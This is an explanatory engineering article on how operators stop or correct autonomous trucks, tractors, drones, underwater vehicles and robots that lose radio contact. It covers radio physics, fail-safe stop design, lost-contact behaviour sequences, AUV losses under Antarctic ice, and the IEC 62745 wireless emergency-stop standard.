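# Stopping and Correcting Autonomous Machines That Work Beyond Reliable Communications

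## Why stopping a machine out of contact is a separate problem

Autonomous trucks, tractors, underwater vehicles and rescue robots do much of their work where no dependable link connects them to a person. Their operators still need a way to stop them, or change what they are doing, when something goes wrong. The long-established way to stop a fixed factory machine is a red button and a few metres of wire, which doesn't work for a machine that has no wire. Suppose a driverless haul truck is rolling down a ramp in an open-pit mine. A controller sees a survey vehicle on the same ramp and presses stop, but a wall of rock blocks the signal. The truck's receiver picks up nothing, as it does when no one has sent a command, so the truck carries on unless its designers planned for a loss of signal.

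An emergency stop is a function, started by one human action, that halts a machine to avert or reduce a danger. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires the function to be available at all times and to override everything else the machine is doing. It also says people should be able to press the button without first working out the consequences. Both requirements depend on the stop command reaching the machine. When it can't, someone has to work out the consequences of stopping in advance, for situations nobody has seen yet.

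A driverless machine at a remote site may still need to be stopped, because people can be near it. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) is a guideline from the NSW Resources Regulator, the mine safety regulator of New South Wales, Australia. It describes how inspectors, mechanics, road crews and drivers of ordinary vehicles still enter the autonomous operating zone, the designated area where machines may run without an operator in control. The regulator takes a death as the maximum reasonable consequence when a machine and a person meet unintentionally there. It also notes that operators who leave the mine for a control room lose the sounds, smells and vibrations that used to warn them early. They may therefore decide to stop a machine late, and the communications link can then add further delay.

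### Why the links fail

Stopping a machine remotely depends mainly on whether the command arrives and how far the machine travels in the meantime. A truck at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. Data rate is seldom the main obstacle, because a stop command is perhaps eight bytes.

Rock and seawater both conduct electricity, and a conductor soaks up radio waves. Engineers measure the effect by the skin depth, the distance over which a wave's amplitude falls to about 37% of its starting value. In a reasonably good conductor it is roughly

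δ ≈ 503 / √(f × σ) metres,

where f is the frequency in hertz and σ the conductivity in siemens per metre. For moderately conductive rock (σ = 0.01) that gives 5 metres at 1 MHz and about 160 metres at 1 kHz. Ten skin depths leave around two billionths of the power. Low frequencies therefore get through rock far better than high ones, but they carry very little data: a link through solid ground may manage only tens of bits per second. Underground mines mostly run cables and antennas along the tunnels instead, and coverage ends where the cabling ends.

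In an open-pit mine, the terrain blocks radio signals. The frequencies that carry megabits per second bend poorly around obstacles, so a mast that reaches a truck a kilometre or more away in plain view can lose another just behind a step in the pit wall. Digging also keeps changing the pit's shape, so last month's coverage map is out of date.

Seawater blocks radio much more than rock does. With σ at about 4, the skin depth is 2.5 metres at 10 kHz, 25 centimetres at 1 MHz and about a centimetre at Wi-Fi frequencies. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), an untethered submersible that follows a stored mission, therefore has to rely on sound once it dives. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a command takes 3.3 seconds to reach a vehicle 5 kilometres away, and the operator waits 6.7 seconds for a reply. Acoustic modems typically reach a few kilometres and carry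 from tens of bits to tens of kilobits per second, with the lower rates at long range. At 80 bits per second, sending eight bytes adds another 0.8 seconds. An AUV cruising at 1.5 metres per second moves only about 5 metres while the command is on its way, so the delay matters less than the risk of losing the message. Echoes off the surface and seabed garble messages, ship noise drowns them out, and layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound away from the vehicle.

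For farm machines, gaps in radio coverage are a bigger problem than delay. Farms have few walls to block a signal, but the distances are long. Over flat ground, a 30-metre mast can in principle have a line of sight to an antenna 3 metres up on a tractor about 30 kilometres away, though a low hill or a belt of trees cuts that range sharply. Mobile operators also build masts where their customers are, which is rarely on farmland. Satellites can fill the gaps. A geostationary satellite adds a delay of about a quarter of a second each way, in which a tractor at 10 km/h moves 70 centimetres, and a low-orbiting one adds some tens of milliseconds.

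After an earthquake or an explosion, a robot may start with a link that carries megabits per second with little delay, then lose it within tens of metres as it crawls under steel-reinforced concrete. Public networks are not much help because masts lose power, the cables between them break, and calls from people nearby congest the network. Masts that keep running on backup batteries may fail within hours.

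These are all order-of-magnitude figures, not design values. The NSW Resources Regulator tells mines to include communications and stop systems in their risk assessments but sets no range or delay for them. That seems right, since the appropriate values depend on the site and the day.

### Active and passive stops

A gym treadmill has both an active and a passive stop. The stop button is an active stop because it halts the belt by sending a command to the motor controller. The cord clipped to the runner's shirt provides a passive stop. If the runner falls back, the cord pulls a key out of the console, and the belt halts because the key is missing.

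IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the international standard for wireless machine controls, defines an active stop as one caused by sending a stop signal and a passive stop as one caused by the absence of a valid signal at the machine. A passive stop can occur because the machine is out of range, the operator's battery is flat or there is interference. A valid signal must pass the receiver's error checks and carry the receiver's own address, so noise from a jammer and messages meant for another machine don't count.

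In the haul truck example, the active stop fails and no one is alerted. The controller could ask for a confirmation, but the confirmation travels over the same bad link. If none arrives, the controller can't tell whether the command or the reply was lost. A passive stop avoids this problem because the failure of the link triggers it. The drawback is nuisance stops, where the truck halts in every patch of radio shadow even though nothing dangerous is happening.

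The same idea is much older in wiring. In a de-energise-to-stop circuit, a current holds a relay closed or a brake off for as long as the machine may move. When the button interrupts the current, a spring opens the relay or applies the brake. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the machine stops. *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, a guide from the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, lists power loss and controller failure as other faults with this effect. In an energise-to-stop circuit, no current flows in normal running, and the button sends one to apply the brake. If that wire breaks, the machine keeps running and the button can't stop it. Unless a separate circuit monitors the wire, people may discover the fault only when they press the button.

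ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), a superseded edition of the emergency-stop standard, extended the principle to pull-ropes by requiring that a rope automatically trigger the stop if it breaks or comes loose. It noted that open-cast mines might find this hard to follow and might need other safety measures. The principle was already hard to apply at large outdoor sites thirty years ago, even with a simple rope.

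De-energising can also fail, because a short circuit across the button can keep the current flowing and worn contacts can weld together. To deal with welding, ISO called for contacts that the button's travel forces apart without relying on a spring. A harder problem is that some dangers need power to end them. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, contrasts protection that simply removes power with protection that must keep doing something, such as emergency cooling. HSE calls these passive and active, though IEC uses the words differently. Active protection, in HSE's sense, depends on its power supply. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recommends extra redundancy where a device cannot fail safe by itself, such as local batteries or a second, different means of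 communication. Lundteigen also notes that fail-safe devices tend to cause more unwanted stops.

### What "stop" means for a moving machine

Once something has triggered the stop, the machine still has to come to rest. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts the ways of doing so into three categories.

| Stop category | What happens | Suitable as an emergency stop? |
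|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled | Yes |
| 1 | The control system brings the machine to rest, then power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The control system brings the machine to rest and power stays on | No |

The 1996 emergency-stop standard already allowed only stop categories 0 and 1. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, assigns the emergency stop to the same two categories. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergency stops because it leaves the motor powered, with only a control system holding it still, and that control system may be what has failed.

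These categories come from fixed machinery and need care when applied to vehicles. A loaded truck on a ramp can keep rolling after its power is cut, because of its momentum and the slope. IFA, using vertical axes as its example, says designers must add a safeguard such as a mechanical brake or a non-return valve where outside forces act. A truck needs brakes that engage when power or pressure is lost. An AUV that cuts its thrusters will drift with the current and rise or sink according to its buoyancy, so knowing that it has "stopped" is little help in predicting where it will be in an hour.

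### How reliable a stop must be

Engineers grade a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work if someone needed it. Two scales are in common use, the performance level (PL), which runs from a to e, and the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. IFA sets them side by side:

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
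| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

SIL 4, at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, is used for systems like railway signalling and is not included in machinery standards. In a mine with 100 trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 600,000 hours a year. If each truck's stop function just meets PL d, at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the expected number of dangerous failures is 0.6 a year. At the bottom of PL c, it is 1.8. Such a failure can cause an accident only if someone needs the stop before anyone finds and repairs the fault.

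IFA explains that designers choose the level by asking whether the likely injury is irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. The worst answer to all three gives PL e. A truck that could kill gets PL d if people seldom come near it but those who do could not dodge it. IFA concludes that the requirements also apply to an emergency stop, because people use it when other safeguards have failed, even though strictly speaking it needs no level because it only backs up those safeguards.

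Operator error and radio outages can both outweigh these figures. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action about one time in ten, and about one time in a hundred at the very best. If the radio is down 1% of the time and the machine has only an active stop, one press in a hundred does nothing, even with a SIL 3 receiver. Lundteigen also gives the SIL scale for functions needed at most once a year, which counts failures per demand, and on that scale one in a hundred is only SIL 1. With a passive stop, the same outage halts the machine, so it no longer counts as a dangerous failure, although the mine loses production.

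### Halting and correcting

An override is any human intervention that replaces what the machine was going to do, either by halting it or by correcting it with, for example, a new route or task. A halt is a single bit of information, and silence can convey it, because people can settle in advance on one action that silence will trigger. Silence can't convey a correction such as "go round by the north road", which needs a working link and an operator who knows where the machine is now. When an AUV is 5 kilometres away, its latest report is already more than three seconds old when it arrives. Delay matters more for corrections, because a late "turn left" may be a wrong turn, while a late halt is usually still worth having.

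Halting a machine helps only if it can stay halted without causing harm. Lundteigen lists systems whose safe state, the condition in which they can remain without causing harm, is not off. An aircraft flies on to the nearest suitable airport, and a nuclear plant keeps its cooling water running. The first design decision is therefore what the machine should do when it loses contact, and the second is the radio. Designers can then decide how long a silence to tolerate before a dead-man timer, a clock that an operator's signal must keep resetting, triggers the chosen action. Next, they set limits that need no link, such as a geofence, a boundary stored in the machine, and plan how people will correct or retake a machine that is already out of reach. Finally, they test the whole arrangement and check it against the rules for mines, farms and offshore work, which a prudent designer will have read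 at the start.

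## Deciding what the machine does when contact is lost

Before a machine is deployed, engineers set its lost-contact behaviour, which is what it does when signals from its operator stop arriving. Stopping is usually the right choice for a wheeled machine on level ground with people nearby. But a drone that cuts its motors in flight will fall, and an autonomous underwater vehicle that stops under an ice shelf may stay there permanently.

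### Working out a sequence

The designer starts by splitting the job into phases, because a behaviour that is harmless in one phase can be dangerous in the next. A haul truck, for example, queues, loads, climbs, descends and tips. For each phase, the designer asks whether each candidate behaviour would endanger bystanders, other machines, the surroundings or the machine itself.

| Behaviour | Where it tends to work | What it can endanger |
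|---|---|---|
| Stop | Level ground, on wheels or tracks | Vehicles behind; anyone who needs the route it blocks |
| Finish the task | Short jobs in an empty area | Anyone who has come in since the last contact |
| Return | A known, clear route | People on the route; the machine, if its navigation is faulty |
| Hold position | Drones, ships, hovering AUVs | The machine and whatever is below it, once the battery runs down |
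| Surface | AUVs in open water | Boats overhead; the AUV, if there is ice |
| Land | Aircraft over clear ground | People underneath |
| Shut a valve | Wells, pipelines, crop sprayers | Anything that depends on the flow, such as cooling |

The designer also has to ask what each behaviour needs, since the fault that broke the link may have disabled that too. A drone needs navigation to return, and a jammer that blocks its control link can also block satellite positioning. Even shutting a valve needs energy. The blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well relied on its own batteries to seal the well once the rig's signals stopped.

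The designer arranges the behaviours that remain after these questions in a sequence. Most silences are short, so the early steps should cause little disruption and be easy to undo, like slowing down or hovering. The last step should leave the machine in a state that lasts without power, signals or working software, if such a state exists. Rules for autonomous ships call this end point a fallback state. The dead-man timer determines how long each step lasts. The designer also needs a rule for when the link comes back. The return of the signal alone should not set the machine moving, because someone may have walked up to it in the meantime.

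### A truck, a tractor, a drone and an AUV

Suppose the haul truck on the ramp weighs 400 tonnes loaded and is descending a 10% grade at 30 km/h when it loses contact. Gravity pulls it downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 40 tonnes. Continuing down would bring it 8 metres closer every second to anyone at the bottom, and reversing to where the radio last worked would move it towards the next truck. The remaining option is to brake, but hard braking on a wet ramp can start a slide, and the truck behind may be in the same radio shadow and receive no warning.

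A reasonable sequence for a truck on the ramp is to slow to 10 km/h when the signal first drops out, which cuts the braking distance to about a ninth, and to come to a controlled stop if the signal does not return. Springs then apply the parking brake, and the truck stands with its lights flashing until a person releases it. Springs are needed because a brake that needs power to hold will eventually release, which is how a BHP ore train ran away in 2018. Trucks behind need obstacle sensors that work without the radio. Elsewhere in the mine, a truck reversing towards the edge of a waste dump should stop at once, and one standing under a loading shovel should stay where it is.

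On a tractor, the implement can be more dangerous than the wheels. A sprayer with a 24-metre boom, applying 200 litres per hectare at 10 km/h, delivers about 80 litres a minute, all of which goes onto one strip of ground if the wheels stop and the pump doesn't. A mower that keeps turning behind a parked tractor is worse, because a stationary tractor looks safe to approach. The stop therefore has to close the spray valves and disengage the power take-off, the spinning shaft that drives the implement, at the same time as it brakes the wheels. The tractor should not finish the row first, even though that would save some crop, because somebody may be standing in it. A raised implement should stay at its current height, held by a valve that needs no engine power, since lowering it could crush someone underneath. The engine can idle briefly in case the link returns, but should then shut down, particularly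 over dry straw, where a hot exhaust can start a fire.

Cutting power is the most dangerous option for a drone flying over people. A 2-kilogram drone falling from 50 metres reaches the ground in about three seconds at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Landing straight down puts spinning propellers among the crowd. Hovering endangers nobody for the moment but drains the battery. The drone might therefore hover briefly, then follow a stored route around the crowd to a landing place checked beforehand, or divert to a nearer one if the battery is low. If it has also lost satellite positioning, it can't follow the route, and a slow descent with lights and a siren may be the best remaining option. Much depends on the flight plan, because even a serious failure has a tolerable outcome if the pilot always keeps the drone within a few seconds' flight of a clear landing place.

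Unlike all of these, an AUV is normally out of contact for most of a mission, so a rule to abort whenever it receives nothing would end every mission soon after the dive. Instead, it continues its task and starts its emergency behaviour if its own checks find a fault or it misses a deadline. In open water, this usually means stopping the propeller, dropping ballast and floating up. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, explain that this works because, where the water is shallower than the hull's crush depth, the vehicle can rise to the surface or settle on the seabed and report its position from either place. Hazards at the surface include waves, fog and ships. Near a coast there is more traffic, and the tide can carry a drifting vehicle onto rocks.

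In open water, operators can still recover a vehicle that fails to surface. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* describes how a faulty navigation sensor sent one of the British centre's AUVs the wrong way in the Celtic Sea. It hit the seabed and got caught in a discarded fishing net. The crew got an estimated position from its emergency beacon but ran out of time and left it there. Another ship collected it a few weeks later.

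### Under the ice

An emergency ascent can trap an AUV under ice. Operators generally trim the vehicle to be slightly buoyant, so that it drifts upwards if everything fails, and dropping ballast makes it rise faster. Beneath an ice shelf, the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, a rising AUV ends up pressed against ice that may be hundreds of metres thick. Ships can't break through ice that thick, and satellite signals don't reach the vehicle.

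The National Oceanography Centre lost Autosub2 in this way, or something close to it. The vehicle, nearly 7 metres long and weighing 3.6 tonnes, was on only its second mission under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. On 16 February 2005 it became trapped beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres in from the edge of the shelf, according to Griffiths and Trembanis (2007). The Centre's *Missing in Action* records that the homing and beacon system gave the team a pinpoint location, but they had no chance of recovering the vehicle. No command could help, even though the ship could still hear the beacon.

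A board of inquiry then investigated the loss without being able to examine the vehicle. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure on the vehicle, but the board could not identify which one. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. An abort would mean that a function meant to save the vehicle had trapped it. The board put the probability that the underlying fault came from manufacture or assembly at 52%, from maintenance at 25%, from design at 14% and from operations at 7%. These are informed judgements made without the wreck, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The board's criticism of the management is better supported. It found that the engineers followed sound practice but had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk when they made design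 decisions.

### Putting numbers on the danger

After the inquiry, the centre needed to know whether it could responsibly send the successor, Autosub3, under the ice. There was almost no record to go on, since only two AUVs had attempted missions under an ice shelf and both were lost. Brito and colleagues therefore asked people. They took 63 faults that had occurred on 28 Autosub3 missions in ordinary waters, and asked ten AUV specialists how likely each fault would be to lose the vehicle in four settings:

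- open water, away from the coast and shipping lanes;
- a busy, fairly sheltered bay up to 40 metres deep;
- sea ice up to 2 metres thick, with a support ship able to break it;
- an ice shelf.

Eight of the specialists answered a direct question about the probability of loss. Another two, together with one of the eight, first said whether loss or survival was more likely and then put a probability on it. The main analysis used the first questionnaire. Each specialist also rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 5, and Brito and colleagues used the ratings as weights in an average,

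p = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where pᵢ is one specialist's probability and wᵢ the confidence rating. That gives one pooled probability for each fault in each setting. Across the 63 faults, these came out as follows:

| Setting | Median chance of loss, given a fault | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Coastal | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| Sea ice | 8.8% | 36% |
| Ice shelf | 17% | 75% |

These are the chances of loss once a fault has happened, not per mission. The middling fault is about nine times as likely to cause a loss under an ice shelf as in open water.

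For faults that triggered an abort, the contrast is much greater. On one mission, a network failure caused an abort after 274 kilometres. The more optimistic specialists put the chance of that fault leading to the loss of the vehicle at 2.7% in open water and 73% under an ice shelf. Five optimists gave estimates for open water and only two for the ice shelf, so some of the difference may come from who answered, but the pessimists' figure for the ice shelf was 76%. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) lists another network failure that sent the vehicle to the surface. The pessimists put the chance of losing the vehicle to that fault under an ice shelf at 84%, their highest figure for any fault in that setting.

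The specialists behind these numbers disagreed widely. When Autosub3's homing failed and it set off in the wrong direction, the crew stopped it with an acoustic command. The specialists' estimates for the same fault under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%. The weighted average is 48%, but a weighted geometric mean, which Brito and colleagues also tried, gives 24%. They rejected the geometric mean for their risk model because a single estimate of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other estimates are. Using the geometric mean lowers the median for the ice shelf from 17% to 2.3%. Both methods put the four settings in the same order, so the ranking is much more reliable than the percentages.

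Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about what else was working. One specialist gave a navigation fault an 80% chance of leading to loss in open water, assuming that the tracking and abort systems had failed too. Most of the others assumed that these backups still worked and gave far lower figures. Brito and colleagues treated this as a misunderstanding to clear up in a later round, which was reasonable because Autosub3 had those backups. A designer choosing a lost-contact behaviour can't dismiss the pessimistic assumption so easily, because faults sometimes occur together.

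To get from faults to missions, the researchers estimated the probability of surviving to a distance r as

S(r) = ∏ (1 − pᵢ/nᵢ),

taken over every fault recorded before that distance. Here pᵢ is the pooled chance that fault i would lose the vehicle, and nᵢ is the number of cases in the record still at risk at that point. In the optimistic model for an ice shelf, survival falls by about 0.10 over the first 30 kilometres and by only 0.02 over the next 70. A vehicle that has already come through the first 30 therefore has a chance of about 0.88/0.90, or 98%, of getting through the rest.

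The operators could add a stage before contact was lost. They would run the vehicle for a set distance in water where they could still recover it, and send it under the ice only if nothing went wrong. For the planned 2009 campaign under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, the centre's director would accept a 10% chance of loss for the smallest set of missions and 23% for the largest. The first estimates of that risk ran from 26% to 96%, depending on the missions and on whether the optimists' or the pessimists' judgements were used. The team brought the estimates within the director's limits by redesigning an actuator that had failed and adding monitored runs of 28 to 48 kilometres.

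Autosub3 went on to cover 510 kilometres under the glacier and came back every time. On one mission, its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice 55 kilometres from the edge. The mission aborted, and the damaged vehicle navigated out to its rendezvous point in open water, which is what an abort should do under an ice shelf. Three of the centre's own engineers put the chance that such a fault would lose the vehicle at 58%. With the collision added to the model, the estimated risk for the two remaining missions was 9%. The director approved them, and both succeeded. The campaign is only weak evidence for the percentages, because even a vehicle with a 20% chance of being lost would usually come back.

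### Returning can fail too

Ran, a 7-metre AUV belonging to the University of Gothenburg, followed a stored route and was supposed to find its own way back to open water. The university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes how the team began each series of dives outside the ice and near the seabed, then progressed in stages to runs close beneath the ice. In early 2024, on the last planned dive of an expedition, Ran did not appear at the rendezvous. The ship turned back from its journey home, and the crew searched without success using acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme Ran was deployed for, reports that Ran is very likely still deep under the Dotson ice shelf.

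Nobody knows why Ran was lost. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, suspects that the vehicle ran into trouble and that something then prevented it from getting out. A faulty return routine or a blocked way out would fit that account equally well. The ship could hear a beacon on Autosub2, but there was no position from which to search for Ran, so a vehicle meant to return also needs a way to be found if it doesn't. Wåhlin openly accepted the risk, calling such a loss a likely end for Ran and a better one than gathering dust in a garage. The university has ordered a successor, with delivery planned for this winter, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*.

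Ice can also arrive during a dive. In February 2019, a team searching for Ernest Shackleton's sunken ship lost an AUV when a large floe drifted over the survey area and blocked its signals, as Baird Maritime's *Search for famed explorer's sailship lost in 1915 called off* reports. For a vehicle working near the ice edge, surfacing can be the right emergency behaviour at the start of a mission but the wrong one by the end. Its designers can't safely decide at launch whether it should surface unless it can detect ice overhead or the operators can update it by sound.

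A vehicle can return more dependably if it has several ways of finding the exit. *Design and deployment of a four-degrees-of-freedom hovering autonomous underwater vehicle* (Stone, Hogan and colleagues, 2010) describes an AUV that worked beneath the 4-metre ice cap of an Antarctic lake and had to return through a melted hole barely wider than itself. It used motion sensors to get near the hole, but after a long run they could be out by nearly 4 metres, about twice the hole's width. Within a kilometre, it could correct its course using an acoustic beacon hung below the hole, and a camera system guided the last part. Over two seasons it travelled 74 kilometres under the ice. It also trailed an optical fibre 0.9 millimetres thick, and Stone and colleagues say the supervision this allowed was crucial on several occasions in preventing the loss of the vehicle. Maintaining contact was the best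 approach there, but it is much harder 50 kilometres under a glacier than over a few kilometres of lake.

### A robot that has to balance to be safe

Like a drone, a two-legged robot falls when it loses power. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between this behavior and machine-safety standards, which treat an unpowered machine as harmless. The robot's safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires power, sensors and working software.

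The researchers, who work at Siemens, tested this with a commercially available humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, carrying small cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A safety controller outside the workspace sent the robot messages over a wireless link. The robot was to halt and stand if no valid message arrived within a set time of at most 192 milliseconds. The researchers broke the link by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired uplink or stopping the safety controller itself, and ran each test three times. In all twelve trials the robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without toppling.

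Twelve successes are encouraging, but a poor system could also achieve them. If the trials were independent, a robot that fell 22% of the time would still pass all twelve about once in twenty attempts. The stopping time also matters. The standard for placing protective devices assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so in 1.3 seconds someone could cover about 2 metres, which is more than the depth of the workspace. The robot can't simply brake faster, because too abrupt a halt can throw it off balance, and a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish the step before it can stand.

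Ding and colleagues could not supply a failure rate for the robot's half of the stop. In a comparable emergency stop for an ordinary machine, two heavy-duty switches cut the power, and that part fails dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. Nobody has such a figure for the balancing software, and the onboard computer isn't safety-rated, so Ding and colleagues don't claim that the complete robot meets a performance level. Their design sensibly requires a person to clear the cause of any stop and acknowledge it before the robot moves again. Standing is only a middle stage, because the robot has to sit down or someone has to support it before the battery runs out.

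### Should silence mean stop?

People disagree about how readily a machine should stop when it loses contact. Stopping protects bystanders, because the operator's information about who is near the machine is increasingly out of date and whatever broke the link may have damaged something else. A stop is also easy to test, and people on the ground know to expect that a truck that has lost radio contact will soon stop.

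The argument against stopping whenever contact is lost is that this happens routinely in these places. In a mine, frequent nuisance stops put staff under pressure to lengthen the timer or bypass it. An AUV under ice usually has no bystanders to protect, and stopping may mean losing the vehicle and all the data it hasn't yet delivered. If a rescue robot halts in the only passage to a trapped person, it blocks the way and the person may die.

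A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. Let q be the probability that a given silence hides a situation where the machine needs to stop, H the harm if it carries on regardless, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better policy when

q × H > (1 − q) × C.

Suppose one silence in 10,000 hides a real danger and a needless stop costs a mine 500 dollars. Stopping then pays if the harm it prevents is worth more than about 5 million dollars, which is in the range that governments use for the value of preventing one death. The choice is therefore closer than it looks, even for a truck. Few mines would want to defend driving on by weighing the cost of stops against a life, and it is better for them to fill the gaps in their radio coverage, which makes needless stops rarer. For an AUV under an ice shelf, carrying on or heading home is clearly better, because the harm that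 stopping would prevent is close to zero and the cost of stopping is the loss of a vehicle like Ran, which cost 38 million Swedish kronor.

The rescue robot is the difficult case, because people could die whichever choice is made and nobody has a good value for q. As a compromise, the robot could wait briefly, then creep back along its own track to the last place where it had a signal, stopping if its sensors pick up anything that might be a person. Even this could disturb loose rubble. The person in charge at the scene should probably make the choice before each entry, since they are the most likely to know who else is in the building.

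## Building a radio emergency stop

A radio emergency stop has to send a stop command to the machine and also halt the machine when no command can get through. IEC 62745, the international standard for wireless machine controls, specifies how the handset and receiver must behave but lets the designer choose the frequency and protocol.

The standard is being revised. IEC published the first edition in March 2017 and circulated a draft of the second in November 2025, with voting open until 20 February 2026. In July 2026, IEC's online shop still listed only the 2017 edition, and the European version of the second edition is planned for publication in June 2027. The draft is marked as subject to change and not to be used for reference. Anyone building a stop now should work to the 2017 text and read the draft only to see what may change.

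### From button to brake

Suppose a crew is repairing the ramp that the haul truck is descending, and the crew's supervisor carries a handset that can stop the truck. The supervisor hits the red button, which latches (stays down until someone releases it). IEC requires that the button never latch without sending a stop command or send one without latching. A button that stayed down but sent nothing would leave the crew believing they had stopped the truck. But if the latch breaks, pressing the button must still send the command. IEC (2026) covers the button in a separate standard, which excludes devices without a mechanical latch.

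The handset transmits the stop command in a frame, a package of bits that also carries an address code and an error detection code. The address code identifies the intended receiver, and without it one handset could stop or start somebody else's truck. The error detection code lets the receiver check whether noise has altered any bits. IEC considers factory-set addresses more robust than ones the user can change, because nobody can defeat them by accident or on purpose. Some equipment sets the address with a row of tiny switches, and one faulty switch would change the truck's address. The 2017 edition says such equipment may need extra checks, and the draft makes them compulsory.

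If the address and the error code are both right, the truck's receiver accepts the frame as a valid signal and acts on the command by switching off its stop outputs. The truck's control system then carries out a category 0 or category 1 stop, depending on the risk assessment.

Many handsets could stop a machine by going silent, since the receiver treats a long enough silence as a stop. According to IEC, sending a stop command first is faster, because the receiver doesn't have to wait to be sure that the signal has gone. That wait should not exceed half a second. Suppose a truck is doing 30 km/h, its brakes take half a second to bite, and they then slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. It needs about 27 metres to stop even if the radio takes no time at all. If a command waits a tenth of a second for its turn to be sent, the truck needs 28 metres, and if the receiver waits for half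 a second of silence, it needs 31, which is too far if someone is standing 30 metres down the ramp. It is best for the handset to send the command and then go silent, so that the silence still stops the truck if the command gets lost.

For silence to work as a stop signal, the handset must keep transmitting even when the operator has nothing to command. It sends neutral frames, which are valid messages that don't set off any hazardous movement. These serve as a heartbeat, a short message repeated at regular intervals to show that the link and the sender still work. A handset may switch itself off to save its battery, but it must first send neutral frames for a period that the manufacturer states, and the machine must stop when that period ends. If the period is too short, the machine's main power switch will open and close more often than necessary.

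### Four kinds of radio stop

IEC distinguishes four stop functions:

| Function | What starts it | When it must work | Colour of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control stop | The operator, for example by releasing a lever | While the radio is in control | Black, white or grey |
| General safe stop | The operator, with a separate latching control | While the radio is in control | Preferably black; red only without a yellow background |
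| Emergency stop | The operator, with an emergency-stop button | At all times | Red on yellow |
| Automatic stop | A fault, or the loss of a valid signal | While the radio is in control | None |

Every system must have the automatic stop and at least one safety-related stop that a person starts deliberately, using a control provided for that purpose. According to a note in the 2017 edition, this deliberate stop is usually a general safe stop or an emergency stop. IEC's draft requires one of the two on any handset that a person carries or mounts on a vehicle.

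The general safe stop and the emergency stop have the same effect on the receiver, which switches off all its safety-related stop outputs. But anyone who has worked around machinery expects a red button on a yellow background to work, including a visitor who finds the handset on a shelf with a flat battery, whereas a black button doesn't create that expectation. If several handsets share control of one machine and someone disables one of them, the machine must stop automatically, because the person holding that handset would otherwise be relying on a button that no longer works.

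The automatic stop must be at least as reliable as the most reliable of the system's other safety-related stops, because it takes over whenever the radio fails. A mine that paired a PL d emergency stop with a PL c automatic stop would have only PL c protection wherever the radio signal was blocked.

### Starting again

IEC specifies how to keep a machine from moving off when contact returns. Suppose the signal drops out while an operator is driving a machine forward by radio, and the operator keeps pushing the lever. The first frame to get through afterwards will contain a "forward" command. IEC requires the receiver to ignore it, and every other command for hazardous movement, until a neutral frame arrives. The operator therefore has to let go of the lever and push it again to move the machine.

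After an emergency stop, someone must reset the system at the handset that triggered it. If people pressed stop on three handsets, all three need a reset. The stop must stay in force at both ends of the link after any single fault or after someone switches the power off and on. Nobody should be able to reset a system with a known fault.

Even with these precautions, a person can reset a portable handset from behind a rock wall, with no view of the truck. IEC suggests adding a fixed reset button where someone can see that the danger zone is clear, but leaves the decision to the risk assessment. On a ramp where people work on foot, the extra button seems well worth having, even though somebody has to drive out to press it.

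### Keeping the stop working after a fault

The 2017 edition requires at least SIL 1 or PL c for each safety-related stop. Under that edition, no single fault may disable the stop, and the system should detect such a fault by the next time someone needs the stop, where reasonably practicable. The draft requires either SIL 1 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, meaning the stop still works after any one hardware fault, or PL c with category 3. Category 3 is a class of circuit design in which a single fault doesn't disable the safety function; it is unrelated to the stop categories. The two editions therefore require much the same thing, but the draft's wording is easier to compare with a manufacturer's certificate.

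A common way to meet the requirement is to give the receiver two processors, each controlling its own relay, and to wire the relays in series so that either one can break the circuit. If the contacts of one relay weld together, the other can still stop the machine. Nobody would notice the failed relay because the stop would still work, so the receiver also has to check after each stop that both relays opened. If one didn't, the receiver prevents the machine from restarting.

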